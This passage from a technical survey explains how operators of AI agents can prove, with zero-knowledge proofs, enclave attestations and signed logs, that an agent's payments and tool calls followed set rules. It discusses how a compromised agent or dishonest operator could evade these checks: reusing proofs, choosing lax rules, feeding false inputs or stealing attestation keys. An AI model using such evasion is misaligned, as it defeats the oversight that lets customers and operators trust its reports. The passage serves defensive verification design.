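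Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, measured this method on calls to commercial language models. A direct call to GPT-4o took 2.2 seconds, and the first notarized call took 3.3. By the 32nd message of a conversation, a notarized call took 7.3 seconds, because each request resent the whole conversation so far. The paper describes the slowdown as typically less than threefold, but at the 32nd message four of the five models exceeded that, and the fastest model took almost eight times as long as without a notary. A request for a bank statement doesn't include earlier requests, so the first-call slowdown of 15 to 80 percent is probably the better guide. Size may be more of a problem. The researchers' own notaries handled 64 kilobytes per session in each direction, so a long statement would take several sessions.

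The operator still chooses which sessions to notarize and which to show, and Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that it could also reuse an old proof. A notarized statement for the whole month is therefore better evidence than a notarized session for each payment, because the bank decides what goes on the statement. The customer should also check the request, since the operator could ask the bank to list only payments under $500.

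### Attestation bound to a proof

An enclave is an area of a processor that the rest of the machine is not supposed to be able to read or change. The hardware can sign an attestation, which contains a hash of the program in the enclave (its measurement) and a short field that the program fills in. The customer trusts the hardware's maker and the program.

An enclave can do a job similar to the notary's by relaying and attesting to messages between the operator and the bank. In tests by Grigor and colleagues, this lengthened calls by at most about 20 percent. Unlike a notary, the relay handles everything in plain text, so a leak would expose passwords as well as payments. In a demonstration trading agent, the researchers used the relay for public market prices and web proofs for confidential calls to the model.

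Gopalakrishna runs the prover itself in the enclave, so that the verifier learns which program read the value. Other designs, he argues, merely place an attestation beside a proof, which lets a cheat swap either one for another. His design ties them together in both directions:

1. The gateway, which in his system requests and checks proofs, issues a nonce, a number for one-time use.
2. The program in the enclave reads the value and computes the commitment C.
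3. It requests an attestation and fills the free field with SHA-384(C ‖ rule identifier ‖ rule version ‖ nonce ‖ action reference). The action reference identifies, for example, the order awaiting approval.
4. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the whole attestation and feeds this into the proof's Fiat–Shamir hash before the proof's own messages, so that every challenge depends on the attestation.
5. The gateway recomputes both hashes, compares the measurement with the approved one, and checks the nonce and the proof.

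Step 3 prevents a cheat from attaching an attestation from an honest run to a different commitment. Step 4 prevents anyone from removing or replacing the attestation in a proof. The attestation and the proof must use the same nonce with the same expiry time. If each had its own, a cheat could combine a fresh attestation with an old proof that hadn't yet expired, or the reverse. The governance team signs the approved measurement as well as the rules, so a compromised agent can't approve a prover of its own.

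The tests used no enclave hardware. A mock authority signed the attestations with a key that anyone could derive, and Gopalakrishna says this provides no security. He claims the tests still show that the protocol is complete and works as software, since the gateway accepted an attestation and proof only when both bindings held and rejected faulty ones at each step. He argues that real hardware would change who issues the attestation and how much work it takes to check, but not the logic of the checks. He hasn't measured how much work that would be. With real hardware, the 608-byte proof would come with an attestation of several kilobytes, and every rebuild of the prover would produce a new measurement for the governance team to sign.

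The test exposed one practical problem in an early version. The prover always included an attestation, but the gateway expected one only if the governance team had registered a measurement. If the team hadn't registered a measurement, every proof failed because the prover and the gateway computed different hashes. The unit tests missed this, and Gopalakrishna found it only when he ran the whole system.

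The attestation identifies the program but doesn't show where its input came from. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, for instance, have no network connection of their own, so all data arrives through the host machine, which the operator may control. A dishonest operator could then supply a false sum, and the enclave would commit to it. Gopalakrishna proposes running the encrypted connection to the bank from inside the enclave and building the means of recognizing the bank into the measured program. Any password for the bank should reach the enclave only after a successful attestation. The host could then delay or block messages but not alter them. He has specified this part but not built it. Even with it, the enclave would receive only what this bank reported, so payments the agent made through another bank would be missing.

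A proof could also identify the program. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a commitment to the agent's program as the agent's identity, and uses a zkVM to prove that the running program matches the commitment. A zkVM proves that an ordinary program ran correctly, so the verifier doesn't have to trust a chip maker. But the program still gets its data from outside, and the proof alone can't show that the data is true.

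### Letting the enclave answer instead

If the customer trusts an enclave to read a payment correctly, a zero-knowledge proof would be unnecessary, because the same enclave could compare the payment with $500 and sign the result. The result would fit in the attestation's free field.

This objection seems right for a single value that the enclave reads and checks immediately. An attacker who can forge attestations could invent a $400 payment, commit to it, prove that it is within the limit and attach a forged attestation. The proof doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can choose a value that really is within the limit.

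Forged attestations are a realistic worry, because anyone who steals an attestation key can vouch for programs that never ran in an enclave. Grigor and colleagues cite attacks that extracted secret keys from enclaves, and others that inferred protected data from side effects of a computation. Leaked data harms privacy but doesn't necessarily make an answer wrong. In several attacks published in 2025, researchers recovered signing keys by attaching equipment to a server's memory. This requires physical access, which an operator has to its own servers.

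A proof becomes useful when the log was committed before the question was asked. Suppose the enclave only records payments as they happen, and log witnesses sign the root every hour. In December, the customer asks a new question about November, and the operator proves the answer on an ordinary computer. A thief who stole the enclave's key in December could not change the November root, and would still need a compliant log that matches it. If the enclave signed answers instead, the thief could sign any answer about November. The recording program also doesn't need to change when customers think of new rules, so its measurement can stay the same.

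The table compares these options with simply showing the customer a signed log.

| The operator sends | The customer learns | The answer can still be wrong because of |
|---|---|---|
| Entries signed by the bank | every payment in those entries | a missing entry or a dishonest bank |
| An answer signed by an enclave | yes or no | missing or false input, or an attestation key stolen at any time before the answer |
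| A proof about an older, witnessed root | yes or no | an entry missing or false when the log witnesses signed, or a flaw in the proof system |

If the customer may see the payments, the signed entries are the simplest choice. Even *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI*, by the zero-knowledge software company o1Labs, advises that most workflows don't need zero-knowledge proofs. Ordinary logs are enough for an operator that only has to convince itself, and a signature on plain text is enough for one that can disclose everything. o1Labs considers proofs worth using when the data is sensitive, the verifier distrusts the operator, and agents delegate work to one another. Requiring delegation seems too strict, since a customer who distrusts a single agent's operator has the same problem.

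## Which rules can be proven of a log

A zero-knowledge proof can cover any rule that a program can check exactly from the log's entries, such as "No payment exceeds $500." Such a rule is called a predicate, and it is either true or false for any given log. "Every message was appropriate for the client" is not a predicate because somebody has to judge what is appropriate, and Gopalakrishna excludes rules of that kind from his system.

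In the formulas below, i numbers the entries of the purchasing agent's log from 1 to n, where n is 10,000. The value pᵢ is 1 if entry i is a payment and 0 otherwise, and vᵢ is the amount in cents. A proof about the whole log must also hash every entry to show that the entries match the root, and the work discussed here does not include that hashing.

### Limits, lists and totals

The payment limit is a threshold rule. For every payment, the prover shows that

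0 ≤ vᵢ ≤ 50,000.

The lower bound is needed because the arithmetic is modulo the large prime q. An entry with the enormous amount q − 100 would leave an unspent limit of 50,000 − (q − 100), which is 50,100 modulo q and so looks harmless. Gopalakrishna therefore proves one statement about the amount and another about the unspent part.

Adapala and Alugubelly use a threshold rule that lets an agent access data only if its clearance is at least as high as the data's classification. In their example both numbers are public inputs, so the verifier could compare them without a proof. The verifier needs a proof only if either number is private.

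For the host rule, suppose the agreed list contains m hosts, written as numbers s₁ to sₘ. A request to host h satisfies the rule if

(h − s₁)(h − s₂)…(h − sₘ) = 0,

because a product is zero only when one of its factors is. With a long list, the prover can instead show that h is in a Merkle tree built over the list, which takes about ten hashes per request for a thousand hosts. The operator may also need to show that a supplier is *not* on a list, for example of sanctioned companies. If the publisher sorts the list before building the tree, the prover can show two neighbouring entries a and b with a < h < b. Nothing lies between neighbours, so h is not on the list.

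To prove a count, the prover keeps a running total, cᵢ = cᵢ₋₁ + mᵢ, where mᵢ is 1 if entry i is of the type being counted and 0 otherwise. Jing and Qi count eight types of message this way. Their circuit also requires each message to match exactly one type, so the prover can't count a message twice or skip it. This means that one message of an unknown type makes the whole proof impossible. To add up payments instead of counting them, the prover replaces mᵢ with pᵢvᵢ.

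A rate is a count within a period. "At most 20 payments per hour" is easy to evade if hours start on the clock, since the agent could make 20 payments at 9:59 and another 20 at 10:00. To cover every possible hour, number the payments in order of time and write tₖ for the time of payment k in seconds. The rule is then

tₖ₊₂₀ − tₖ ≥ 3,600 for every k,

so that any 21 payments in a row span at least an hour.

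### Order in time

"Every payment follows an approval" depends on what came earlier, so the prover has to carry some memory from one entry to the next. Assume that one approval covers one payment, namely the next one. The memory is then a single state, which is 1 if there is an unused approval and 0 if there isn't:

- an approval sets the state to 1;
- a payment is allowed only in state 1, and sets it back to 0;
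- any other entry leaves the state unchanged.

The two short logs below start in state 0 and differ only in their third entry.

| Entry | Passing log | State afterwards | Failing log | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | 1 | approve | 1 |
| 2 | pay | 0 | pay | 0 |
| 3 | approve | 1 | search | 0 |
| 4 | pay | 0 | pay | none: not allowed |

Two equations per entry express the whole machine. Let aᵢ be 1 for an approval and 0 otherwise, and let sᵢ be the state after entry i. Then

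sᵢ = aᵢ + sᵢ₋₁(1 − aᵢ − pᵢ) and pᵢ(1 − sᵢ₋₁) = 0.

The first equation updates the state, and the second forbids a payment in state 0. At entry 4 of the failing log, p₄ is 1 and s₃ is 0, so the left side of the second equation is 1 and no proof exists.

This rule is weak, because an approval for $20 of paper would also cover a $480 payment to a stranger. A better rule requires the approval and the payment to have the same order number and amount. The machine must then store every open approval, so the proof takes more computation.

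Real rules for agents tend to be of this stronger kind. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a retail policy that requires an agent to identify a customer before looking up an order. The formal version requires that an earlier call looked up the customer by email, succeeded, and returned the order's owner. Another policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. The history of tool calls may not show how the customer originally paid, so the checker queries the shop's database. A proof about the log could cover this rule only if the operator had logged the result of that query.

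Kamath and colleagues' software checks each tool call before it runs and makes the model try again if the call would break a rule. It doesn't use zero-knowledge proofs. Without the software, two leading models of 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, followed the rules in 77.4 percent and 83.7 percent of cases, respectively. With it, both reached 100 percent. An operator that intends to prove that a log complies with such a rule should probably enforce the rule this way first, since a single violation in 10,000 entries makes the proof impossible.

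A finite log can't show that some rules about time were broken. If every payment must eventually get a receipt, a payment without one when the log ends on 30 November may still get one in December. The rule needs a deadline, such as 24 hours, and must specify how to treat payments made on the last day.

*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by proving rules about a secret system instead of its log. The rules combine "next", "eventually", "always" and "until", and a proof covers every possible run of the system. Within two hours, the prototype could handle systems with about 4,000 states, or about two million if the system consists of simple linear rules. A language model is far too large for this, but a small gateway that blocks unapproved payments might not be. The customer would still need evidence that the operator runs the same gateway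 that the proof covers.

### Text, signatures and a second log

A customer may want to know that no outgoing message contained an access key, which might be "key-" followed by 40 letters or digits. Programmers describe such patterns with regular expressions. To check whether a text matches one, a program reads the text character by character and updates its state using qₖ = δ(qₖ₋₁, cₖ), where qₖ is the state after k characters, cₖ is the kth character and δ is a fixed table of moves. The text matches if the last state is an accepting one.

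*Reef* (Angel, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that produced proofs of this kind for documents of 32 million characters, about three times the length of the purchasing agent's log. Checking a proof took less than a second. The method can also prove that a document does not match a pattern, and it skips irrelevant parts of the text. Such proofs can also be used for approvals that arrive by email. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* describes a system for email that generates proofs two to six times faster than earlier methods.

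Patterns can also find fields, such as the amount in a payment entry. The format must then rule out ambiguous entries. Some programs read the first amount in `{"cents":100,"cents":90000}` and others read the second, so a proof could cover $1 while the bank paid $900.

If the bank signs its receipts, the rule for each payment is Verify(K, eᵢ, σᵢ) = 1, where K is the bank's public key and σᵢ is its signature on the entry eᵢ. The same formula works for approvals signed by a manager. Since K is normally a public input, the customer learns which bank the operator uses. The operator can hide this by keeping K private and proving that K is on a list of accepted banks' keys.

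Two logs agree if they contain the same payments, possibly in a different order. The prover packs each payment's reference and amount into one number, giving a₁, a₂, … for the agent's log and b₁, b₂, … for the bank's. It then shows that

(z − a₁)(z − a₂)… = (z − b₁)(z − b₂)…

for a random z that it learns only after both roots are fixed. The logs {3, 5} and {4, 4} have the same total, but with z = 10 the products are 35 and 36. This one test exposes both invented and missing payments. The operator needs the bank's entries to compute it, but the customer needs only the bank's root.

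The most general rule is that a given program P, run on the log, returns "pass". P can combine all the rules above, and the verifier identifies it by its hash. Parts of the rule can be private. In *zk-Agreements* (2025), the witness contains confidential contract terms as well as the record of what happened, and the public input contains only the observable outcome. Because the verifier can't see the terms, it needs another reason to accept them, such as both parties' signatures on a commitment to them.

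| Rule | What adds most to the cost | What a valid proof reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Limit or range | number of entries times the bits in each amount | all amounts are within the bounds |
| On or off a list | length of the list, or hashes per lookup | all items are on (or off) the list; if the list has one item, the item itself |
| Count, sum or rate | reading the fields; for rates, comparing times | the exact total, or only that it is below a limit |
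| Order in time | how much the state machine must remember | the required order held throughout |
| Text pattern or field | number of characters and complexity of the pattern | whether the text matches, and any field the proof makes public |
| Agreement of two logs | hashing the second log | the logs contain the same payments |
| Signatures | number of signatures and the signature scheme | the holder of a given key signed each entry |
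| Policy program | number of instructions the program runs | everything the program outputs |

### "Never" and "at least once"

To prove that the agent never paid more than $500, the prover has to read all 10,000 entries in the log, because any entry it skipped could be a $900 payment. Proving that every payment follows an approval also requires reading every entry, because any skipped entry could be a payment without prior approval.

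To prove that the agent checked the sanctions list at least once in November, the prover needs only one suitable entry and its inclusion proof. With SHA-256 and a Merkle tree, this takes about 45 blocks of hashing instead of 190,000, and the verifier doesn't learn which entry was used. To prove that the agent checked at least five times, the prover needs five different entries. "At most once" is a "never" rule, because it means that the agent never checked a second time.

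Proving that a "never" rule was broken takes just as little computation, since one entry is enough, but the operator has no reason to prove it.

Proving the limit for a random sample of entries takes less computation than proving it for all of them, but it can show only that violations are rare, not that there are none. Suppose the customer picks 300 entries at random from a log of 10,000 after the operator has fixed the root, and the operator proves that those 300 obey the limit. If one percent of all entries break the limit, the sample includes at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. If only one entry breaks it, the sample misses that entry 97 percent of the time.

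### From a sentence to equations

A proof system works with equations, so somebody has to translate each rule. For the approval rule we did this by hand. Gabbay gives a general method for statements in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or" and "for every". The number 0 means true, any positive number means false, and the translation follows a few rules:

- "t equals u" becomes (t − u)²;
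- "A and B" becomes A + B;
- "A or B" becomes A × B;
- "for every entry" becomes a sum over all entries;
- a range check is 0 if the number is in range and 1 if it isn't.

Since nothing is negative, a sum is zero only if every part is zero. A product is zero if at least one factor is.

Suppose each entry has a field pᵢ that is 1 if the entry is a payment and a field gᵢ that is 1 if it refers to an approval, and that both are 0 otherwise. The rule "every entry is either not a payment or has an approval" then holds exactly when the sum of pᵢ²(gᵢ − 1)² over all entries is zero. A search without an approval contributes 0 × 1 = 0, an approved payment 1 × 0 = 0, and an unapproved payment 1 × 1 = 1.

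The next step turns columns of numbers into polynomials. Through any n values there is exactly one polynomial of degree at most n − 1. If the first three amounts are 3, 5 and 9, for example, it is x² − x + 3, which takes those values at x = 1, 2 and 3. A rule about every entry then becomes a claim that some polynomial F(x) is zero at x = 1, 2, …, n. This is true exactly when F(x) is a multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − n), so the prover can commit to the quotient Q(x) and show that

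F(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − n) · Q(x)

at one random point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. With 10,000 entries, d is in the tens of thousands, while there are about 2²⁵⁰ points to choose from, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing. This is how many proof systems check thousands of entries with a short proof.

Gabbay's sum of squares works for ordinary numbers but not for remainders. Modulo 23, three false equations that are off by 1, 2 and 8 give 1 + 4 + 64 = 69 = 3 × 23, which counts as zero and therefore as true. Systems that use remainders normally multiply each equation by a random number before adding, so that errors are very unlikely to cancel. Gabbay says he chose his version for clarity rather than implementation. He names Zinc, a proof system that works with integers, as a possible target, and is still studying how to translate to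 Halo2, which uses remainders. The method also defines range checks as 0 or 1 without giving an equation for them, so a compiler would need another technique for the $500 limit.

His longer example shows how to handle rules that refer to other entries. The table that proves 2² = 4 has one column each for 2² = 4, 2¹ = 2 and 2⁰ = 1, and each of the first two columns contains a pointer to the next. A table with only the first column fails, even though 2² = 4 is true, because the column it points to is missing. Pointers can also link payments to approvals that name an order. Each payment i gets a pointer r to an earlier entry, and the rule requires entry r to be an approval with the same order number and amount. All the pointers must be different so that one approval can't cover two payments.

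Gabbay's paper contains the translation, a theorem that the translation preserves truth, and a format for certificates, but no implementation. He and Andrew Mendelsohn developed a proposal for a practical version, which Mendelsohn presented at a workshop in May 2026.

### Tying a proof to one agent and one request

A proof that a payment is within policy is dangerous if an agent can attach it to a different payment. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* deals with this by putting four conditions into one relation:

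- **Agent:** the prover knows the secret key behind the agent's public identifier.
- **Request:** the private request, for example "pay this supplier $312.40", has the public hash h_q.
- **Context:** private facts about the situation, such as the risk level, have the public hash h_c.
- **Policy:** the policy with the public identifier pid allows this request, given the context and the agent's private attributes.

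Without the first condition, another agent could reuse the proof, and without the second, the agent could use it for a larger payment. The public input also contains a one-time number and a timestamp. The gateway accepts a valid proof only if it hasn't received the number before and the timestamp is within an allowed window.

The prototype covers less than the model. Its proof links the agent, a hash of the agent's whole plan and a policy built into the circuit, but it doesn't contain the context or the policy's identifier. The gateway handles repeats.

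Even the proof's link to the plan is doubtful. The paper lists SHA256(plan) = h_plan among the conditions the proof checks, but the whole circuit has only 531 constraints. SHA-256 mixes 32-bit words in 64 rounds, and about eight constraints per round are far too few for that. The software almost certainly computes the hash outside the proof. If so, the proof doesn't show that the plan with this hash satisfied the policy, and the gateway would have to see the plan to check.

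The paper also leaves open how to handle delegation. If the purchasing agent passes a task to a second agent, the second agent would have to prove that its request is allowed and that it has no wider powers than the first agent gave it.

### What the answers give away

Zero knowledge hides the log behind each single answer, but a series of answers can reveal a great deal.

A series of proofs can reveal a hidden number even if each proof is sound and perfectly zero-knowledge. Suppose a customer knows that a payment was at most $500 and can ask whether it was at or below any limit they choose. If the payment was $312.40, the customer could ask about $250 (no), $375 (yes) and $312.50 (yes), and would then know that it was between $250.01 and $312.50. Each answer halves the remaining range, so 16 answers are enough to find the exact amount, and 32 answers are enough for any hidden 32-bit number.

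Totals have a similar weakness. If the operator reveals total spending up to 29 November and then up to 30 November, the difference is the spending on 30 November, which may be a single payment.

A missing proof can also reveal information about the log. In Gopalakrishna's test, the honest software doesn't produce a proof for a $12.5 million order because the limit is $10 million. An outsider can't be sure why the proof is missing, but can make a good guess. Suppose that 5 percent of logs contain a violation, and that the software fails to produce a proof for 1 percent of the others. A missing proof then raises the probability of a violation from 5 to about 84 percent. In the search for the $312.40 payment, a missing proof would be as useful as the answer "no".

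A rule can reveal information even before anyone proves it. If the agreed list of hosts is public, it may show which suppliers the operator uses. A new rule about refunds suggests that there was a problem with them. Berrang and colleagues warn that in extreme cases a public specification could completely determine the secret system, and they leave open how to design safer specifications.

Finally, the traffic can leak information. If the agent needs a proof for each payment, anyone who can count the proofs can count the payments. The time it takes to make a proof may also depend on the private data.

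The most effective remedy for the threshold search is to fix the questions in advance. The contract between operator and customer can specify a few rules and the dates on which the operator will report whether each one holds. If a sum is between zero and $500, five yes-or-no answers that each halve the range still leave about 1,560 possible amounts, counted to the cent. The operator has to count its answers to all customers together, because customers can share them. It can also combine several rules into one, so that the customer learns only whether all of them hold.

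Another option is to limit who can rely on an answer. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* proposes designated-verifier proofs, which are tied to one auditor's public key. Nobody else can tell a real proof from a simulated one, so the auditor can't use it to convince a third party. The auditor can still tell others the answer, but they would have to trust its word. The drawback is that a customer could not use such a proof as evidence in court.

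To limit what traffic reveals, Gopalakrishna lists padding, batching and private information retrieval, but he hasn't tested them. The operator could add dummy entries so that every month's log has the same length, and could send all proofs at the same hour each day, even on days without payments. Private information retrieval would let an agent fetch a rule from a database without revealing which one. Padding and batching increase the prover's work, and batching is unsuitable when a payment has to wait for its proof.

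### Who writes the rule

If an agent could define its own rules, an attacker who controlled it would choose one that was easy to satisfy. Gopalakrishna's example is a limit of 2³¹, which in cents is about $21 million. The agent could then produce a valid proof that it complied.

In his system, a governance team writes and signs the rules. Each rule in the registry has an identifier, a version, a type, an owner and parameters, including the unit. Without the unit, a limit of 50,000 could be read as cents or dollars. The gateway checks a rule's signature when the team publishes the rule and every time the gateway reads it. In tests, the gateway rejected an unsigned rule and a rule signed with the wrong key.

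This arrangement is designed for a single company that doesn't trust its own agents. An outside customer has no reason to trust a governance team that works for the operator, so the customer should read the rule and sign it too, or at least keep its own copy of the identifier and refuse proofs about any other rule.

A proof needs the rule's version because rules change. Suppose the limit falls from $500 to $400 on 15 November. A proof for the whole month must apply the limit in force at the time of each payment, vᵢ ≤ limit(tᵢ), and the public input must identify both versions. Gopalakrishna ties each proof to one version, and a proof for an old version fails under a new one. This is safe, but it could block legitimate payments during a policy change, and he leaves open how long an old version should remain valid.

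A version number alone doesn't stop somebody from changing the rule and keeping the number. The authorization paper therefore defines the identifier as a hash of the policy's code and its version, although its prototype doesn't use one. Gabbay's certificate also identifies the compiler version and the key that the verifier uses. A faulty compiler could turn the right rule into the wrong equations, and a verifier with the wrong key would check a different rule.

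Rules can also turn out to be wrong, which is a reason to keep the log. *System for Privacy-Preserving Cryptographic Auditing Using Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes storing a proof of compliance instead of the raw events, to save space and reduce the damage from a leak. But if the customer later finds that the November rule missed a second payment tool, an operator that kept only the proof can't check whether the agent complied with the corrected rule.

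## Proofs built for one rule: fixed circuits and range proofs

A programmer can turn a rule into a set of equations, which cryptographers call a circuit, and write proving software for that rule alone. A fixed circuit is one written for a single purpose. Three projects have built such software for agents and timed it on real computers, whereas Adapala and Alugubelly only simulated their timings.

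### A hidden order and a $10 million limit

Gopalakrishna's system, the Proof Gateway, can prove that a hidden number is no higher than a public limit. In his example, a trading agent prepares an order worth $7.35 million for a client whose limit is $10 million. A second agent, which checks risk, has to approve the order without seeing the amount. In cents, the hidden number v is 735,000,000 and the limit is 1,000,000,000. The trading agent makes a Pedersen commitment to v and proves two range statements:

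- v is at least 0 and less than 2³²;
- 1,000,000,000 − v is at least 0 and less than 2³².

Since 2³² is 4,294,967,296, both statements are true, and the second number is 265,000,000. The gateway itself computes the commitment to the second number by subtraction, so the agent can't substitute a different number.

An order for $12.5 million satisfies the first statement, because 1,250,000,000 is below 2³². But the difference is −250,000,000, which modulo the large prime q is far above 2³², so the agent can't prove the second statement. When both statements are true, the two numbers add up to less than 2³³, which is far below q, so the sum can't have wrapped around and v is at most the limit. With 32 bits, the method can handle orders of up to about $42.9 million.

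### Two ways to prove a range

The simpler of Gopalakrishna's two engines is about 300 lines of Python. It splits v into 32 bits and commits to each bit as Cᵢ = bᵢG + rᵢH. Cᵢ is a multiple of H if the bit is 0, and Cᵢ − G is a multiple of H if the bit is 1. The prover uses Schnorr's protocol to show that it knows the multiplier in one of the two cases, without revealing which.

The prover forges the transcript for the false case by choosing a challenge in advance and running the steps backwards. The two challenges must add up to the Fiat–Shamir hash, so the prover can choose only one of them and has to answer the other honestly. The bit commitments, multiplied by 1, 2, 4 and so on, must then add up to the commitment to v.

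Each bit needs its own commitment and transcripts, so a proof for 64 bits is twice as long as one for 32. The second engine produces much shorter proofs with a method from *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2017). The method treats the bits as a list a and the powers of two as a list b. The hidden number is their inner product, the sum of the products of matching items. For the number 5, a is (1, 0, 1, 0), b is (1, 2, 4, 8), and the inner product is 1 + 4.

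Sending both lists would take 2n numbers for n bits. *A Survey of Multivariate Polynomial Commitment Schemes* (2023) explains that a recursive argument reduces this to 2·log₂(n). Each round halves the lists:

1. The prover multiplies the first half of a by the second half of b, which gives 1·4 + 0·8 = 4, and the second half of a by the first half of b, which gives 1·1 + 0·2 = 1. It sends both results.
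2. The verifier picks a random number x, say 2.
3. The new a is x·(1, 0) + (1, 0)/x = (2.5, 0), and the new b is (1, 2)/x + x·(4, 8) = (8.5, 17).
4. The inner product of the new lists should be 5 + 4x² + 1/x² = 21.25, and 2.5 × 8.5 is indeed 21.25.

Real proofs use remainders instead of fractions and commitments instead of open numbers. They also mask the bits and check that each is 0 or 1. Five rounds reduce 32 bits to a single pair of numbers, and each round adds two elements to the proof. The proof by Bünz and colleagues has nine further elements, for a total of 19 elements of 32 bytes each, or 608 bytes.

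Gopalakrishna measured both engines on one virtual processor with a reported speed of 2.1 GHz. The figures are medians from a single logged run, except for the proving time of the 16 separate proofs, which is the proving time for one proof multiplied by 16.

| Statements | Engine | Proof size | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 32 bits | Bulletproofs | 608 bytes | 6.2 ms | 1.02 ms |
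| One, 32 bits | bit by bit | 28.3 KB | 749 ms | 766 ms |
| One, 64 bits | Bulletproofs | 672 bytes | 11.5 ms | 1.78 ms |
| One, 64 bits | bit by bit | 56.5 KB | 1,450 ms | 1,500 ms |
| Sixteen, 64 bits, separate | Bulletproofs | 10,752 bytes | about 184 ms | 28.5 ms |
| Sixteen, 64 bits, combined | Bulletproofs | 928 bytes | about 173 ms | 13.7 ms |

The difference in size comes from the mathematics, but the difference in speed probably comes largely from the programming language, since the Bulletproofs engine is written in Rust and the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits with either method. Combining 16 statements makes the proof much smaller and halves the verification time, but hardly reduces the prover's work. Gopalakrishna therefore recommends making combined proofs in the background.

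The 32-bit figures need correction. Gopalakrishna's abstract gives 6.2 milliseconds and 608 bytes for the whole threshold rule, but his table of measurements gives them for one range statement, and the rule needs two. Two 32-bit statements together have as many bits as one 64-bit statement, so a proof of the whole rule should be about 672 bytes and take about 11.5 milliseconds to produce and 1.8 to verify. He allows 10 to 50 milliseconds for a check during a tool call, so the rule still fits unless the limit is near the low end.

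He timed the complete case, from looking up the rule to writing the audit entry, only with the simpler engine. It took a median of 1,514 milliseconds, almost exactly the sum of that engine's proving and verifying times. The table's figures for the simpler engine may therefore already cover both statements, in which case the two engines' figures aren't quite comparable.

### Binding the proof to one request

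The prover first feeds the Fiat–Shamir hash the gateway's one-time number, the rule and its version, the names of both agents, the time and the order's reference, so that every challenge depends on the request.

The Schnorr example modulo 23 shows why a proof made for one order fails when it is reused for another. Suppose the hash for the first order gives the challenge 5, and the prover's message 8 and answer 5 pass the check. The agent then attaches the same proof to a second order, for which the gateway computes the challenge 9. The left side of the check, 2⁵, still leaves a remainder of 9, but the right side, 8 × 13⁹, now leaves 1. Designers can easily make mistakes when deriving the challenge from a hash. Bünz and colleagues had to correct the Fiat–Shamir section of their own paper after the security firm Trail of Bits reported an error.

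Gopalakrishna ran eleven adversarial tests, and the software behaved as intended in all of them. Besides the tests of signed rules, versions and the audit chain, they covered:

- flipping one bit of a valid proof, and swapping two of its bit commitments;
- reusing a valid proof with a different one-time number;
- committing to a "bit" with the value 2, with 2,000 random attempts to forge the proof that it was 0 or 1.

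The gateway accepted none of the forgeries. Such a test would expose a missing check, but random guesses would almost never find a subtle flaw. Gopalakrishna describes it as a sanity check rather than a security proof.

Another nineteen checks tested the system over MCP and Agent2Agent, a standard for messages between agents. His paper describes only some of these checks. Over MCP, the tests sent an acceptable order, one with no proof, one with a tampered proof, one with a valid proof made for a different order, and one above the limit. Only the first should go through. An order sent over Agent2Agent appeared in the same ledger, since both protocols use the same gateway. These results hold only if the gateway is the only way to place orders, because an agent with another route doesn't need a proof.

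### One number is not a log

The proof for the $7.35 million order covers only that order. It contains no log root, and it would still verify if the agent had placed ten larger orders the same day. The gateway keeps a hash-chained log of the proofs it checked, but the range proof doesn't refer to that log.

The operator could extend the method to the purchasing agent by putting a commitment to the amount in each of the 10,000 log entries, using zero for entries that aren't payments. Sixteen bits are enough for a $500 limit, since 50,000 cents is less than 2¹⁶. The operator would need two range statements per entry, or 20,000 in all. At Gopalakrishna's 16-bit speeds of 3.3 milliseconds to prove and 0.62 to verify per statement, proving would take about 66 seconds and verifying about 12.

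The proof would be efficient enough for a monthly audit, but it wouldn't show that the rule was followed. A range proof doesn't check the entry itself, so it can't show that the committed amount matches the one written there, or that an entry with a committed amount of zero isn't a payment. Proving this requires a circuit that takes the bytes of each entry as input.

### Counting messages in a circuit

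Jing and Qi's zk-MCP circuit reads the bytes of each message and outputs a count for each of the eight message types and one unsalted hash per message. It is written in Circom, a programming language for circuits, and has a fixed number of slots. Each slot holds one message of up to 64 bytes in the form `{"type": "X"}`. Every byte after the end of the message must be zero, so a prover can't hide extra text in the unused space. For example, a message with a one-character type takes up 13 bytes, and the other 51 must be zero.

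Real MCP messages follow the standard JSON-RPC 2.0 format, and a tool call includes the tool's name and arguments as well as a message type. Software outside the circuit must therefore reduce each message to its type first, and the proof doesn't cover that step. Payments of $900 and $9 would give the circuit the same input.

Jing and Qi tested versions with 1 to 512 slots on two machines with eight-core processors. They report that the number of constraints grew in proportion to the number of messages, while setup and proving times grew faster. Verification time stayed roughly constant. They chose eight messages as the best size for agents, balancing proving time against the need to handle several messages per session.

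A circuit built for eight messages accepts exactly eight, so a session with five would need a smaller circuit or three dummy messages, and the dummies would distort the counts. The purchasing agent's 10,000 calls would need 1,250 proofs, even if each call fit into 64 bytes. The auditor would also need evidence that these proofs cover every call in the log exactly once.

The design makes reused proofs hard to detect. The session identifier is sent with the proof but isn't part of the public input, so an agent could reuse a proof from a short, cheap session for a more expensive one. Without salts, two honest sessions with the same sequence of types produce the same hashes, so the auditor can't assume that identical hashes mean reuse. Adding the session identifier to the public input would fix this, much as the Proof Gateway's one-time number does.

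### Token use and authentic output

Jing and Qi announce two more ambitious proofs. The first is meant to show how many tokens an agent used, so that others can check its bill. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and model providers usually charge by the token. The second is meant to show that an output is authentic and came from a model of the promised quality.

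The circuit they describe computes neither. It doesn't take a token count as input, and a message count is a poor substitute because one message may use fifty tokens and another fifty thousand. To prove token use, the circuit would have to split the full text into tokens or check a count signed by the model's provider.

The circuit also has no input that identifies a model. Jing and Qi envisage a registry with a commitment to each certified model, but the circuit doesn't use it. Proving that a particular model produced an output would take far more computation than counting types. Gopalakrishna cites a proving time of about 15 minutes for a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model.

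### An overhead of 4.14 percent

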